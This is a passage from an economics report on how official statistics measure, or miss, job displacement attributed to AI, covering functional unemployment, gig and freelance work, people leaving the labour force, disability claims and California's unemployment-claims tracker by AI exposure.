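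Unlike U-6, the measure counts the copywriter as functionally unemployed if she delivers meals for 40 hours a week and earns less than the threshold. It also counts a cleaner who has earned a poverty wage for 20 years in a job that technology has not affected. Critics therefore object that the rate measures poverty pay more than lost work, and the U-6 figures support them. U-6 was 7.9% in July, so roughly 17 of the 24.9 points must come from people with jobs who are not on involuntary short hours. U-6 also fell slightly between March and July, which suggests that low pay drove the increase in functional unemployment too. Since the threshold rises with prices, a worker whose pay lags behind inflation can become functionally unemployed without losing an hour of work.

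Ludwig defends the measure by arguing that the headline rate is too imprecise to describe the health of the job market, according to CBS News' *Nearly 25% of U.S. workers are "functionally unemployed," economic analysis finds*. On this view, a person who cannot live on her earnings has not meaningfully found work, and a statistic that groups her with well-paid professionals hides the problem. He also argues that a strong market should draw people in with good jobs and rising wages, whereas in 2026 functional unemployment was rising as participation fell.

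The reply is convincing for a measure of hardship but much less so for a measure of displacement. Joan Robinson's concept of disguised unemployment depends on how a worker's job compares with the one she lost, whereas the Institute compares her pay with a fixed threshold. If a copywriter used to earn $70,000 and now earns $35,000 in a shop, the Institute counts her as functionally employed.

### Recovering the lost occupation

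To connect any of these rates to AI, researchers need to know people's previous occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Alternative Measures of Labor Underutilization for States (Archived Tables)* covers all six rates state by state, but the monthly release breaks down only the headline rate by occupation, and only into broad groups. Those tables classify employed people by their current job. A displaced programmer who now works in a shop is therefore counted among the 13.9 million people in sales occupations, which slightly lowers the unemployment rate for sales, and she does not appear in the figures for programming.

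Individual survey records offer a partial solution because researchers can use them to compute a rate for any group they choose. Fairlie and Wu (2026) did this for recent graduates in the summer of 2026 in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. Also counting people who said they wanted a job added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' unemployment rate, but neither rate was significantly higher than in earlier summers. The wider rate still leaves out graduates working short hours or in jobs below their training.

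Researchers can also use the records to follow the same person over time. The CPS interviews each household for four consecutive months, skips it for eight, and then interviews it for four more. Up to three-quarters of one month's sample is therefore also in the next month's, and up to half is in the sample a year later. Researchers match people by household and person number, then check that sex and age agree. They can then see, for example, that a woman recorded as a programmer in March 2025 was recorded as a sales assistant in March 2026. For people who have since left the labour force, the earlier interview also supplies an occupation, which the later one often lacks.

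Suppose researchers link the survey records of 1,000 people who were programmers a year ago. Now 30 are unemployed, 10 are marginally attached, 20 are on involuntary short hours and 40 work full time in shops or call centres. The other 900 still have full-time professional jobs. By former occupation, the unemployment rate is 30 out of 990, or 3.0%. The equivalent of U-6 is 60 out of 1,000, or 6.0%. Adding the 40 people in jobs below their training raises it to 10.0%. These numbers are invented, but the survey already collects all the data needed for the calculation. It also collects weekly earnings in the fourth and eighth interviews, exactly a year apart, so researchers could add the change in pay for employees.

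Sample size is the main obstacle. An occupation with 500,000 workers would have about 200 people in a monthly sample of 110,000, and at most 150 of them could be linked to the next month. If 2% of those lost or changed jobs, there would be three people to study. Pooling a year of data, as EPI does for young graduates, enlarges the sample but makes it harder to tell when changes happened.

The links also have gaps and errors that can distort estimates of displacement. The survey follows addresses, so it loses anyone who moves house, and people who lose a job may be especially likely to move. After the eight-month break, interviewers ask about occupation afresh, and coders sometimes classify an unchanged job differently, so the data show a false change of occupation. Comparing the results with those for less exposed occupations removes some of that error, provided it is equally common in both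 groups. Linking also cannot help with graduates who never got a first job.

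## Counting gig, freelance and informal work

Suppose the copywriter's agency dismisses her at the end of March 2026, having paid her $15,000 since January. From April she delivers meals through an app for about eight hours a week while she looks for another writing job. The app company pays her $6,000 by the end of December.

The household survey counts a delivery worker as employed in any month when she made a delivery during the survey week, since any paid work is enough. If she made none that week and tells the interviewer she has no job, the survey counts her as unemployed. Her official status can therefore switch back and forth while her situation stays the same.

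When a worker loses a payroll job in April and starts working through an app, she is no longer counted in employer payrolls, because the app company treats her as a contractor. She also drops out of the wage records that employers file with the states each quarter. Any unemployment benefit she can claim is based on her old wages, since platform work normally doesn't qualify her for benefits.

The copywriter does reappear in tax records. US businesses report what they pay contractors on 1099 forms, which show the total for the year but not when it was paid. *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023* (Garin, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) sorts contractors by whether most of their earnings in the year came from wages or from self-employment. By that measure, the copywriter is mainly a wage earner. Before the pandemic, about 85% of platform workers used the work to supplement wages from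 a main job. But an annual total can't show whether someone delivered meals while holding an office job or started after losing that job in March.

### Surveys, tax forms and business counts

The Contingent Worker Supplement is an occasional set of extra CPS questions about temporary and contract work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* (2024) estimates that 11.9 million people were independent contractors in their main job in July 2023. That was 7.4% of employed people, up from 6.9% in May 2017. Another 1.9 million were contractors in a second job.

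The supplement also records contractors' preferences. About 80% liked their arrangement, and 8.3%, or roughly a million people, wanted a traditional job. That second figure is the supplement's closest measure of disguised unemployment among contractors, but it is rough because it can miss people who lost a better job and now prefer freelancing to the jobs on offer.

Garin and colleagues consider 1099 forms the best source for platform work. They tracked payments from more than 90 labour platforms and found that the number of people these platforms paid tripled between 2019 and 2023, to about 5.6 million. Most of the growth came from delivery work during the pandemic, and nearly all of it was among people who took in less than $20,000 a year.

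Reporting rules leave gaps in these records. Since 2017, some large platforms have filed a form only for workers who receive more than $20,000 a year, which removed nearly a million people from the annual count. Ride-hailing companies typically use that form, while most delivery companies report anyone who earns at least $600. The copywriter's $6,000 is therefore in the data if she delivers meals but may be missing if she drives passengers. Congress has since raised the $600 threshold to $2,000 for payments from 2026 onward, so counts for this year will leave out more of the smallest earners.

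A total for all contractors would have hidden the growth in platform work. The number of non-platform contractors who filed a business tax return fell by 11.5% between 2018 and 2023, while contractors of every kind made up about 11% of the workforce in both years. Almost all of the fall had happened by 2020, so ChatGPT, which was released in late 2022, can't have been the main cause.

The Census Bureau counts businesses that have no paid employees, most of which are one person working alone. There were 30.4 million in 2023, according to Morris County EDC's *Census Bureau Data Tell the Small Business Story*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Nonemployer Businesses are Key Contributors to Gig Activities and Economic Growth Nationally* (2025) lists 1.43 million sole proprietors working as couriers and 1.36 million driving taxis and similar vehicles. In 2018, the fifth-largest gig industry had 435,000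 and couriers were not in the top five, so the number of couriers more than tripled by 2023. Couriers' receipts averaged about $13,000 in 2023, before fuel and other costs.

These Census figures depend on people declaring their business income, and many platform workers do not. Garin and colleagues found that the share of them who filed a self-employment return fell from around 70% in 2018 to 55% in 2023. In 2023, about 3.0 million people with platform income filed a business return. That is close to the Census total for couriers and taxi drivers, and a little over half the number of people the platforms paid.

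Private surveys that ask about side work produce much larger numbers. Gig Economy Data Hub's *how many gig workers are there* draws on several of them to estimate that at least 42 million Americans do some form of gig work. The surveys define gig work differently and ask about different periods, so the estimate is a poor measure of change over time.

| Source | Who it counts | Figure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
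| Monthly CPS | Self-employed people at work in one week, unincorporated businesses only | 8.3 million (October 2026) | Under a month |
| Contingent Worker Supplement | Independent contractors in their main job, in one week | 11.9 million (July 2023) | 16 months |
| 1099 tax forms | People whom platforms paid at any time in the year | About 5.6 million (2023) | One to two years before researchers can use them |
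| Census count | Businesses with no employees and, in most industries, receipts of at least $1,000 | 30.4 million (2023) | 16 months after the year ends |
| Private surveys | Anyone doing some gig work | At least 42 million (2025) | Varies |

Beech gives the delay for the tax forms, and the Census delay comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases 2023 Nonemployer Statistics* (2025), dated 15 May 2025. Only the monthly CPS is fast enough to show a change while it is happening, and it has some data on hours as well as headcount. Of the 8.3 million self-employed people at work in October, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 3.5 million working under 35 hours. Only 440,000 of those gave an economic reason, such as slack business.

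### What a one-week question misses

The household survey can also make the opposite mistake and count people with gig income as jobless. Axios' *America's gig workers are hiding in plain sight* (2023) describes a test of this by the economists Anat Bracha and Mary Burke. They took people whom the standard CPS questions would class as unemployed or outside the labour force, then asked them about specific activities such as cleaning houses or driving for Uber. Some were earning money they had not mentioned. If many displaced workers leave out gig work in the same way, the headline unemployment rate misses fewer of them than its rules imply.

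The length of the reference period also affects who is counted. The 2023 supplement covered only people already classed as employed in the CPS, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions About Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements July 2023*. Someone who drives for work in two weeks out of four, and says she has no job in the other two, would have had about an even chance of being included. For the July 2026 round, the Bureau's *Proposed Revision of Information Collection* (2026) sets out questions about app-based work over four weeks, which would also go to people who are not employed.

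*Report on Cognitive Testing for the 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement* (Kaplan, Walker and Narine, 2026) describes the Bureau's test of the new questions on 472 members of an online panel in December 2025. Of the 243 who had done app-based work in the past four weeks, 30 had done none in the past week, so a one-week question would have missed about 12% of them. Of 39 people who had at first reported no work in the past week, 13 had worked for pay during the four weeks, four of them through an app. The researchers recruited gig workers on purpose, so none of these shares applies to the population, but the longer period did find people whom the standard one leaves out.

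### Platform work after a job loss

Several studies suggest that some people turn to gig platforms when they lose a job. One study, covering about 120 American markets, compared people before and after a layoff, before and after Uber arrived, and with and without a car. Once Uber was available, laid-off workers who could drive for it were 3.8% less likely to receive unemployment benefits.

The comparison with people who had no car makes the result more convincing, because a change in the local economy would probably have affected both groups. But Uber did not provide records of who drove, and Nickerson, one of the researchers, acknowledges in the Foster School of Business's *When the Gig Economy Becomes a Safety Net* that the study cannot properly measure the size of the effect. If the effect is real, platform work lowers benefit claims as well as the unemployment rate, so both measures miss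 some of the people who turn to it after losing a job.

Garin and colleagues looked for the same behaviour during the pandemic. Among people who had only wage income in 2019, industries where more workers received unemployment benefits in 2020 also had more workers start platform work in 2020 or 2021. Young workers had the highest rates of both. In all, 2.1 million people joined platforms in 2020 and 3.1 million in 2021.

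Garin and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which seems right. Demand for deliveries soared just as restaurants were laying off staff, so some people may have joined because the work was plentiful. Annual records also cannot show whether a person lost a job before starting to deliver. Bank records include dates but have become less complete, since up to 70% of drivers may now take their pay on platform-issued debit cards.

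Unemployment benefits also affect how many people do this work. In 2020 the government temporarily extended them to platform workers, and Garin and colleagues cite an estimate that about 26,000 people who relied mainly on platforms, only about 1% of such workers, gave up the work as a result. Joan Robinson described the same choice, between open unemployment and selling matches.

Platform work rarely replaces a full-time job. According to the television station KTVZ, DoorDash reported in 2023 that 90% of its couriers worked under 10 hours a week, and Uber reported that 48% of its workers did. Most displaced workers do not become self-employed either. In the January 2026 survey of people who had lost long-held full-time jobs, 8% of those working again were self-employed or unpaid in a family business.

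None of these studies shows that workers in AI-exposed occupations are turning to platforms. The Uber launches came before generative AI, and the tax series ends about a year after ChatGPT's release. The wage forms in the tax data identify the employer's industry but not the worker's occupation, so researchers can't distinguish a programmer from a receptionist at the same software company. A proper test would need each person's former occupation, the date of the job loss and their later platform income.

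### Online freelance markets after ChatGPT

AI can also displace freelancers directly, without anyone dismissing them. If a self-employed copywriter loses half her clients, official statistics show her loss only as shorter hours or, much later, as lower receipts on a tax return.

Online marketplaces such as Upwork record each contract and payment, so researchers can see changes in freelance work sooner. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou compared Upwork freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected most, such as copy-editing, with those in less affected ones, before and after its release in November 2022. In the following months, the more affected group's monthly jobs fell by about 2% and its earnings by about 5%, relative to the less affected group. Average pay per job therefore fell by roughly 3%, which a count of freelancers or contracts would not show.

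Job advertisements on these sites fell much further. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, postings for writing and coding work fell by 21% relative to those for work that relies on manual skills. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research and puts the fall in demand for easily replaced skills, such as writing and translation, at 20% to 50%. Demand for AI-related tasks rose, while novices fared worse even in work where AI complements people.

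The gap between a 5% fall in earnings and a 20% to 50% fall in demand exists partly because the studies measured different things. Writing and translation are narrower categories than a broad group of affected occupations, and the later studies had more time for effects to build up. Established freelancers may also keep their regular clients while newcomers find nothing to bid for. If so, studies that follow people who already had work will understate the loss, just as layoff figures do for employees.

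These are some of the clearest signs that AI has replaced paid work, because the fall came soon after ChatGPT's release and was concentrated in tasks it does well. They don't show how much income people lost overall. A translator who gets less work on Upwork may find clients elsewhere or take other tasks online. Some people in the Bureau's test of its new questions were using apps to find work training AI.

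National tax records showed no collapse in professional services contracting by 2023. Garin and colleagues count 1.76 million contractors in the industry who filed a business return that year, slightly more than in 2021. The number with profits of at least $15,000 rose by about 4%. But the industry also includes lawyers, accountants and engineers, so a severe fall among translators could easily go unnoticed in the total.

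The Census category of independent artists, writers and performers is a little closer to the affected work. It grew from 908,000 sole proprietors in 2018 to 1.04 million in 2023. Average receipts rose by 17%, from about $20,800 to $24,300, while consumer prices rose by about 21%, so the typical business may have been slightly worse off. Comparing averages five years apart doesn't show when receipts fell behind prices or whether AI was involved, and newcomers with small sidelines could have held down the average.

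### Where informal work is the usual fallback

Disguised unemployment of the kind Robinson described is most likely in countries with little unemployment insurance and many family businesses. Suppose a call-centre agent in Manila earns 25,000 pesos a month and her parents' shop brings in another 20,000. She loses her job and starts working unpaid in the shop. The shop sells no more than before, so the household's monthly income falls from 45,000 pesos to 20,000. The Philippine labour force survey still counts her and her parents as employed, because it counts unpaid work in a family business as employment.

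The Philippine underemployment rate might capture some displacement that the unemployment rate misses. It counts employed people who want more hours, an additional job or a new job with longer hours. In 2024 it averaged about 12%, compared with about 4% for unemployment. If call centres cut jobs and former agents went to work in family shops, underemployment could rise while unemployment barely moved. The underemployment rate would still miss a former agent who works long hours in the shop and does not want more, and her loss would show only in her earnings.

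India went through a much larger shock in 2020, when a national lockdown closed most workplaces. The main annual measure in its Periodic Labour Force Survey counts people as employed if work was their main activity over the past year or they worked for at least 30 days that year. On that measure, unemployment fell from 5.8% in the year to June 2019 to 4.8% in the year to June 2020, even though the second year included the lockdown. Agriculture's share of workers rose from about 42.5% to 45.6%, partly because people who had lost work in the cities returned to family farms.

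Other indicators showed the damage. The survey's weekly measure for urban areas, which counts anyone who worked at least an hour in the week as employed, put unemployment at about 21% between April and June 2020. Earnings took longer to recover than employment. According to Azim Premji University's *State of Working India 2023*, income from self-employment two years after the lockdown was still about 85% of its level in the same quarter of 2019.

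The cause in India was a pandemic, and displacement by AI would probably be slower and smaller. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that 0.4% of jobs in low-income countries are highly exposed to AI, compared with 5.5% in high-income countries. A gradual loss of that size would be even less likely to show up in an annual unemployment rate. More promising measures are the earnings of self-employed people and the share of workers who are unpaid family helpers, especially in cities with many call centres and software firms. Both also vary with harvests and with how carefully interviewers record women's work on family farms, so researchers would need to compare these cities with places that have few exposed jobs.

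## Finding people who have stopped looking or never started

Surveys can record the job of a delivery driver or an unpaid helper in a family shop, but people outside the labour force have no job to record. The United States had 105.0 million such people in October 2026, of whom only 6.0 million said they wanted a job. Most of the others were retired, studying, ill or caring for someone, and would have been outside the labour force even without AI. Anyone in this group whom AI has pushed out of work is counted with them, and no single statistic separates the two.

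| Group | Where it appears | What else moves the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Discouraged workers | Monthly CPS count (448,000 in October 2026) | Sampling error, and how people explain why they are not searching |
| Others who want a job | Monthly CPS count (5.6 million) | Illness, childcare and study |
| Graduates who stay in study | College enrolment | Size of the graduating class, fees, loan rules and student visas |
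| Early retirees | Share of people in their fifties and early sixties who say they have retired | Ageing within the group, pension rules, and share and house prices |
| People on sickness or disability benefits | Benefit records | Eligibility rules, pension age, ageing and health |

These categories overlap. A 61-year-old bookkeeper with a bad back who loses her job could truthfully tell an interviewer that she has retired, that she is too ill to work or that nobody would hire her. In Britain, the number of people aged 50 to 70 outside the labour force rose by almost half a million during the pandemic, and retirement was the most common reason they gave. In *The Real Level of Unemployment 2022*, Beatty, Fothergill and colleagues (2022) think that some of this rise probably fed into sickness benefit claims.

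### Why the discouraged-worker count is a narrow test

Discouraged workers are the obvious place to start, because they say they have stopped looking for lack of jobs. But the count has strict conditions. The copywriter is not included if she says she isn't searching because she is retraining or minding her grandchildren. She also drops out of the count a year after her last application, even if she thinks her chances are poor. A graduate who went straight from a bachelor's degree to a master's without looking for work is never counted.

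The count of discouraged workers is also small and erratic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) treats a change in the count as statistically significant only if it reaches about 150,000. In the earlier example of one million lost jobs, about 157,000 people left the labour force. Even if all of them became discouraged workers in the same month, the increase would barely be statistically significant.

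The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 651,000 discouraged workers in November 2025. The next month it revised that figure slightly and reported a fall of 183,000, to 461,000. By November 2026 the count was 328,000, about half what it had been a year earlier, even though hiring was weak. This is reasonable evidence against large numbers of experienced workers giving up the search and blaming the job market, but we can infer little from it about people who leave the labor force for other reasons or never start looking.

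The count of discouraged workers may also miss women more often than men. In October, before seasonal adjustment, women were 53% of the people outside the labour force who wanted a job but only 38% of discouraged workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This may be because more women cite family responsibilities, which puts them in a different category. The gap matters for measuring AI displacement because women hold most clerical jobs, many of which are highly exposed to AI.

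Counting everyone who wants a job avoids most of these conditions. The total includes 4.4 million people whom even U-6 leaves out, because they have not looked for work in the past year or could not start a job. The total ranged from 5.7 million to 6.0 million between June and October 2026, with no clear trend. But people can say they want a job without being ready to take one, so the total mixes those who would start tomorrow with those who would like to work one day.

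### Adjusting participation for age

Early retirees and full-time students often say they do not want a job, so neither count includes them. They still lower the participation rate, the labour force as a share of everyone aged 16 and over. The US rate was 61.8% in November 2026, down 0.1 percentage points over the month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

Participation falls as a population ages, even if nobody changes their behaviour. To remove that effect, researchers hold each age group's share of the population at its base-year level and let only the participation rates change. The invented example below uses two groups.

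| | Share of adults, base year | Participation, base year | Share of adults, later | Participation, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55 | 65% | 80% | 60% | 79% |
| 55 and over | 35% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| **All adults** | | **66.0%** | | **63.4%** |

Overall participation has fallen by 2.6 percentage points. If the population shares had stayed at their base-year levels, the later participation rates would give an overall rate of 0.65 × 79 + 0.35 × 40, or 65.35%. Ageing therefore accounts for about 1.95 points of the fall, and lower participation among the under-55s accounts for the other 0.65. Only that 0.65 could be a sign of displacement, and it could equally come from longer study or more illness.

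Adjusting for age in practice requires narrower bands than "55 and over", because the average age within that group also rises. Separate results for each band are also useful, because more work among people in their sixties can offset less work among people in their twenties in the overall figure.

Lower immigration also slows labour force growth and tends to reduce overall participation, even if nobody has given up looking for work, because new immigrants are mostly of working age. Adjusting for age removes only part of this effect, because immigrants and people born in the country can have different participation rates at the same age. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that, with net immigration near zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough by most estimates to stop unemployment rising.

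Monthly changes in the labour force are a poor guide. The labour force shrank by 178,000 in November, after growing by about 1.6 million between July and October, when participation rose from 61.4% to 61.9%. Gould notes in *A weakening labor market* that the share of all adults in work did not change in November. This share is useful alongside the unemployment rate because it does not depend on whether jobless people are looking for work, though it also needs adjusting for age.

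### When lost jobs became sickness claims

Job losses have turned into inactivity on a large scale before. In Britain, the number of people out of work on incapacity benefits, which support people whose health limits their ability to work, rose from about 750,000 at the end of the 1970s to about 2.5 million in the early 2000s. General health was slowly improving over the same period, while coal mines, steelworks and factories closed. Former miners and steelworkers with injuries or illnesses could claim these benefits, which often paid slightly more than unemployment benefits and came with less pressure to look for work.

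Beatty and colleagues estimate how many claimants would have jobs if their local economy were strong. They start from the claim rate in a part of southern England that they regard as fully employed, then adjust it for each district's health, using death rates that allow for the age of the population. Claims above that benchmark count as hidden unemployment:

hidden unemployment = actual claims − (southern claim rate × relative death rate × working-age population)

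Suppose 4% of working-age adults in the south claim disability benefits, and a former mining district has a death rate 20% higher than the south's. Raising the southern claim rate by 20% to allow for the district's poorer health gives a benchmark of 4.8%. If 10% of the district's 100,000 working-age adults claim, the 5,200 claimants above the benchmark count as hidden unemployed.

Under this method, an estimated 790,000 of Britain's 2.57 million claimants were hidden unemployed in early 2022. The standard survey measure of unemployment was 1.31 million at the time. In Wales, more than half of all unemployment was hidden, compared with about a fifth in London. Earlier estimates, made with a slightly different method, were 1.02 million in 1997 and 1.15 million in 2002.

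Beatty and colleagues accept that these people really are ill, and do not suggest that the claims are fraudulent. They argue that many people with similar health problems have jobs in places where employers are short of staff. The argument is good, but the size of the estimate depends on death rates being a fair guide to disabling illness. Depression and back pain keep many people out of work without killing them. If former industrial districts have more of these conditions than their death rates imply, the method overstates hidden unemployment there. Job loss can also damage health, in which case the illness is real and weak demand for labour is still part of the cause.

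Nearly all the original miners and steelworkers had reached retirement by 2022, so most people on benefits that year were not from that group. Where jobs remained scarce, employers preferred healthier applicants, so people in the next generation with health problems were the last to be hired. AI could have a similar indirect effect. If a displaced office worker takes a shop job that would have gone to someone with a chronic illness, the loss appears as a benefit claim by a person who never worked in an exposed occupation.

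The American precedent is Social Security Disability Insurance, which pays people with a sufficient work record who can no longer do substantial work. Autor and Duggan (2003), in *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment*, found that the share of non-elderly adults receiving it rose by 60% between 1984 and 2001, when the number of recipients reached 5.3 million. They attribute the growth to easier screening, weaker demand for less-skilled workers, and benefits that replaced a rising share of low earners' wages.

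Autor and Duggan compared states, using each state's mix of industries to predict how many jobs it would lose. After 1984, people without a high-school diploma who lost work were about twice as likely to leave the labour force as before. They calculate that this change lowered the measured unemployment rate by half a percentage point, equivalent to roughly 700,000 people at the time.

Average health was improving in the United States too, so worse health is an unlikely explanation for the growth. But the 1984 rules gave more weight to pain and mental illness, and many of the new recipients had genuine conditions that examiners would previously have considered too mild. Even if every recipient was ill, the estimate holds as long as people who would once have kept searching after a job loss could now claim a benefit instead.

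Neither precedent applies fully to AI. Disability insurance replaces a smaller share of a programmer's pay than of a labourer's, and people in their early twenties often lack the work record to claim it. The precedents apply better to a clerk or call-centre agent in her fifties. British incapacity claims also took about two decades to level off, so benefit records are unlikely to give an early warning.

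### Exits from exposed occupations

If AI is already pushing workers into retirement, study or sickness, people in exposed occupations should be leaving the labour force more often than they used to. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) tested this with CPS records in *AI and Jobs*, a study for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. They divided occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure and calculated the share of workers in each group who were outside the labour force a year later.

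The workers most exposed to AI left the labour force at the lowest rate, and that rate had been roughly flat since 2022. The flat trend is more useful evidence against a wave of exits than the low rate, because these workers are better paid and better educated than average, and such people leave the labour force less often anyway. Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the analysis with four other exposure measures and got broadly similar results.

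Eckhardt and Goldschlag also looked for people changing careers. Workers highly exposed to AI switch occupations more often than others, but their switching rate had barely changed since mid-2022 and was lower than before the pandemic. Their moves into less exposed occupations had been falling since 2019 and remained well below the 2018 level. Eckhardt and Goldschlag take this to mean that workers are not retreating from AI. It could also mean that these workers have fewer openings to move to, which would fit Ahn and Carollo's finding that moves between employers fell most among highly exposed workers.

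Later data have weakened one of the study's reassuring results. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. *What is really happening to jobs*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), extended the comparison into 2026 and found increases of 0.77 and 0.85 points. Unemployment has still not risen faster among the most exposed workers, but the gap between the groups has nearly closed. SIEPR updated only the unemployment comparison. The study's exit and switching results date from August 2025, so they cover a full year only for people who were in their jobs by the summer of 2024, before AI agents were widely used.

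The exit test cannot detect people who never entered an exposed occupation, because it covers only people who already work in one. A fall in hiring can even lower the exit rate. Suppose an occupation has 20 young workers, of whom 10% leave the labour force each year, and 80 older workers, of whom 4% leave. The exit rate is 5.2%. If employers stop replacing young workers until only 10 are left, the exit rate drops to 4.7%, even though the occupation has lost ten jobs and each age group still leaves at the same rate.

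Eckhardt and Goldschlag examined young workers and recent graduates separately and found unemployment rising slowly in both groups, whether or not their occupations were exposed to AI. But the CPS sample is small for this purpose, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first* notes that its size limits comparisons between more and less exposed workers within narrow age groups.

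### Young people who never started

Counting the young people in an occupation can reveal a drop in new entrants that following those already there would miss. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, scored each occupation's exposure at successive stages of AI, from before chatbots to agents, and compared the increase with changes in the CPS between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026. For every 12-point rise in exposure on a 100-point scale, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8%. Unemployment among young people who had worked in those occupations did not rise, which suggests that fewer were entering. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, found a similar shortfall of young workers in payroll records.

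Dominski and colleagues found no such pattern between 2017 and 2022, but they do not claim to have shown that AI caused the fall. Adjusting for how much of each occupation's work people do from home reduces the estimate by up to half.

When the number of young workers in an occupation falls, the missing workers are not necessarily jobless. Some have probably taken jobs in healthcare and services, where the number of young workers held up. Others may be studying, or neither working nor studying. The share of young people in neither work nor study is a useful measure because it includes those who are not looking for work, but it has to be read alongside enrolment. Suppose 80 of every 100 people leaving college have jobs, 12 are studying and 8 are doing neither. Two years later the numbers are 74, 18 and 8. The share doing neither is unchanged, although six fewer people have jobs and six more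 are studying.

Enrolment can rise for many other reasons, so a convincing test would compare fields of study. If AI were sending graduates back to college, applications for further degrees should grow faster among people with marketing degrees than among nurses. In Dominski and colleagues' data, the fall in young workers was concentrated among those without a degree, mostly in office and customer service work. For them, the share in neither work nor study is probably a better indicator than enrolment in master's courses.

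The evidence on graduates is mixed. Fairlie and Wu's wider unemployment rate showed no significant rise. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) measures how long graduates took to find a first job. Those who went into highly exposed jobs used to find work sooner than their classmates. That advantage shrank for people who graduated from 2022 onwards, and in the full sample it reversed, but it began to shrink months before ChatGPT's release. The study measures the wait from a person's final degree, so it leaves out the two years a graduate might spend on a master's because nobody is hiring.

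## Using benefit claims and layoff notices

A layoff often leaves a written record, unlike a decision to stay at university. The worker may apply for unemployment benefits, and a large employer may have to notify the state or explain the cuts publicly. These records appear within days or weeks and do not depend on a survey sample.

### How a dismissal becomes a claim

Unemployment insurance in the United States is a set of state programmes that replace part of a worker's old wages while she looks for a new job. When the copywriter's agency dismisses her, she can apply to her state for benefits by filing an initial claim. The state then checks why she left and whether she earned enough in recent quarters. Her employer may contest the claim because, in most states, its taxes rise when former staff draw benefits. *AI layoffs are coming* (Munis, 2026) cites research in which a quarter of applicants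 said their employer had contested their claim.

The national count comes out every Thursday for the week ending the previous Saturday. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026) put it at 215,000 for the week to 27 June. Claims can include people the headline unemployment rate misses. The copywriter's claim stays in the count even if she starts delivering meals the following week or stops looking for work.

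Many people who are out of work never claim benefits. New graduates have no earnings record to support a claim, and the programmes do not normally cover freelancers and other contractors. People who find a job within a fortnight may not bother to claim. Others qualify but assume they do not, or do not know how to apply.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Characteristics of Unemployment Insurance Applicants and Benefit Recipients* (2023) measures this gap. In February and May 2022, CPS interviewers asked unemployed people who had worked in the past 12 months whether they had applied for benefits since their last job.

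| Unemployed people who had worked in the past 12 months | Share who had applied |
|---|---|
| All | 26% |
| Lost a job or finished a temporary one | 37% |
| Quit | 11% |
| Aged 16 to 24 | 8% |
| Aged 25 to 54 | 31% |
| Aged 55 and over | 35% |
| Aged 25 and over, high-school diploma only | 36% |
| Aged 25 and over, bachelor's degree or higher | 23% |

About 3.0 million of these 4.1 million people, or 72%, had not applied for benefits, and a few did not answer. Of those who had not applied, 55% believed they were ineligible and 17% expected to start work soon. Another 10% gave reasons such as not needing the money, not knowing about the benefits or having trouble with the application.

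The question left out new entrants and people who had last worked more than a year earlier, who together made up about a third of the unemployed. The applicants in the table were therefore only about 17% of all unemployed people. But some of the rest were probably about to apply, since only 19% of people unemployed for less than five weeks had applied, compared with 37% of those unemployed for 15 to 26 weeks.

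Low application rates for benefits among young people and graduates are a particular problem for research on AI, because many researchers expect its effects to appear in those groups first. The Bureau's occupational figures suggest that only about 16% of unemployed people from professional jobs, a group that includes programmers, teachers and nurses, had applied for benefits.

The Bureau had not published a newer round of these questions by July 2026, though experts told Munis in March that the 2022 figure still held. *Why Women Need a Stronger Unemployment Insurance System* (2026), from NELP, a group that campaigns for workers' rights, reports that 25% of unemployed women and nearly 30% of unemployed men received benefits in the first half of 2025. Those shares are not comparable with the Bureau's, which count applications and cover only people who had worked recently.

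Claims also depend on where people live. NELP's *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up With the Rise in Unemployment* found that the number of recipients fell between 2025 and 2026 in Ohio, Illinois and much of the Southeast, even though hiring had slowed. Differences in claims between states can therefore reflect their benefit systems as much as job loss.

### California's tracker

The weekly national count does not show claimants' occupations. California asks claimants for their occupation, and in June 2026 it became the first state to publish a tracker of claims by AI exposure. The California Policy Lab, a research centre at the University of California, built the tracker with the state's Employment Development Department. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and the first results.

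When people file a claim, they choose from a drop-down list the occupation that best fits their last job, and nobody verifies the choice. The list uses an old classification with broad categories, so the researchers match each category to the modern occupations it covers. They then average those occupations' exposure scores, giving more weight to the ones that employ more Californians.

For example, the category "computing and account-recording occupations" includes bookkeepers, who have an exposure score of 0.80, general office clerks (0.58) and stock clerks (0.18). The weighted average is 0.53, and every claimant who picks the category gets that score. Stock clerks make up about a fifth of the workers in it, so someone who filled shelves in a warehouse may receive the same score as a bookkeeper.

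Finally, Hyman and colleagues sort the claims into three groups. The top quarter, scoring 0.49 or more, count as high exposure, and the bottom quarter, scoring below 0.12, count as low. The rest are in the middle. The warehouse worker's claim therefore counts as high exposure, although a score of 0.18 would have put it in the middle group. The researchers repeated the analysis with scores based on how people use Claude, and with stricter cut-offs for high exposure, and found similar overall trends.

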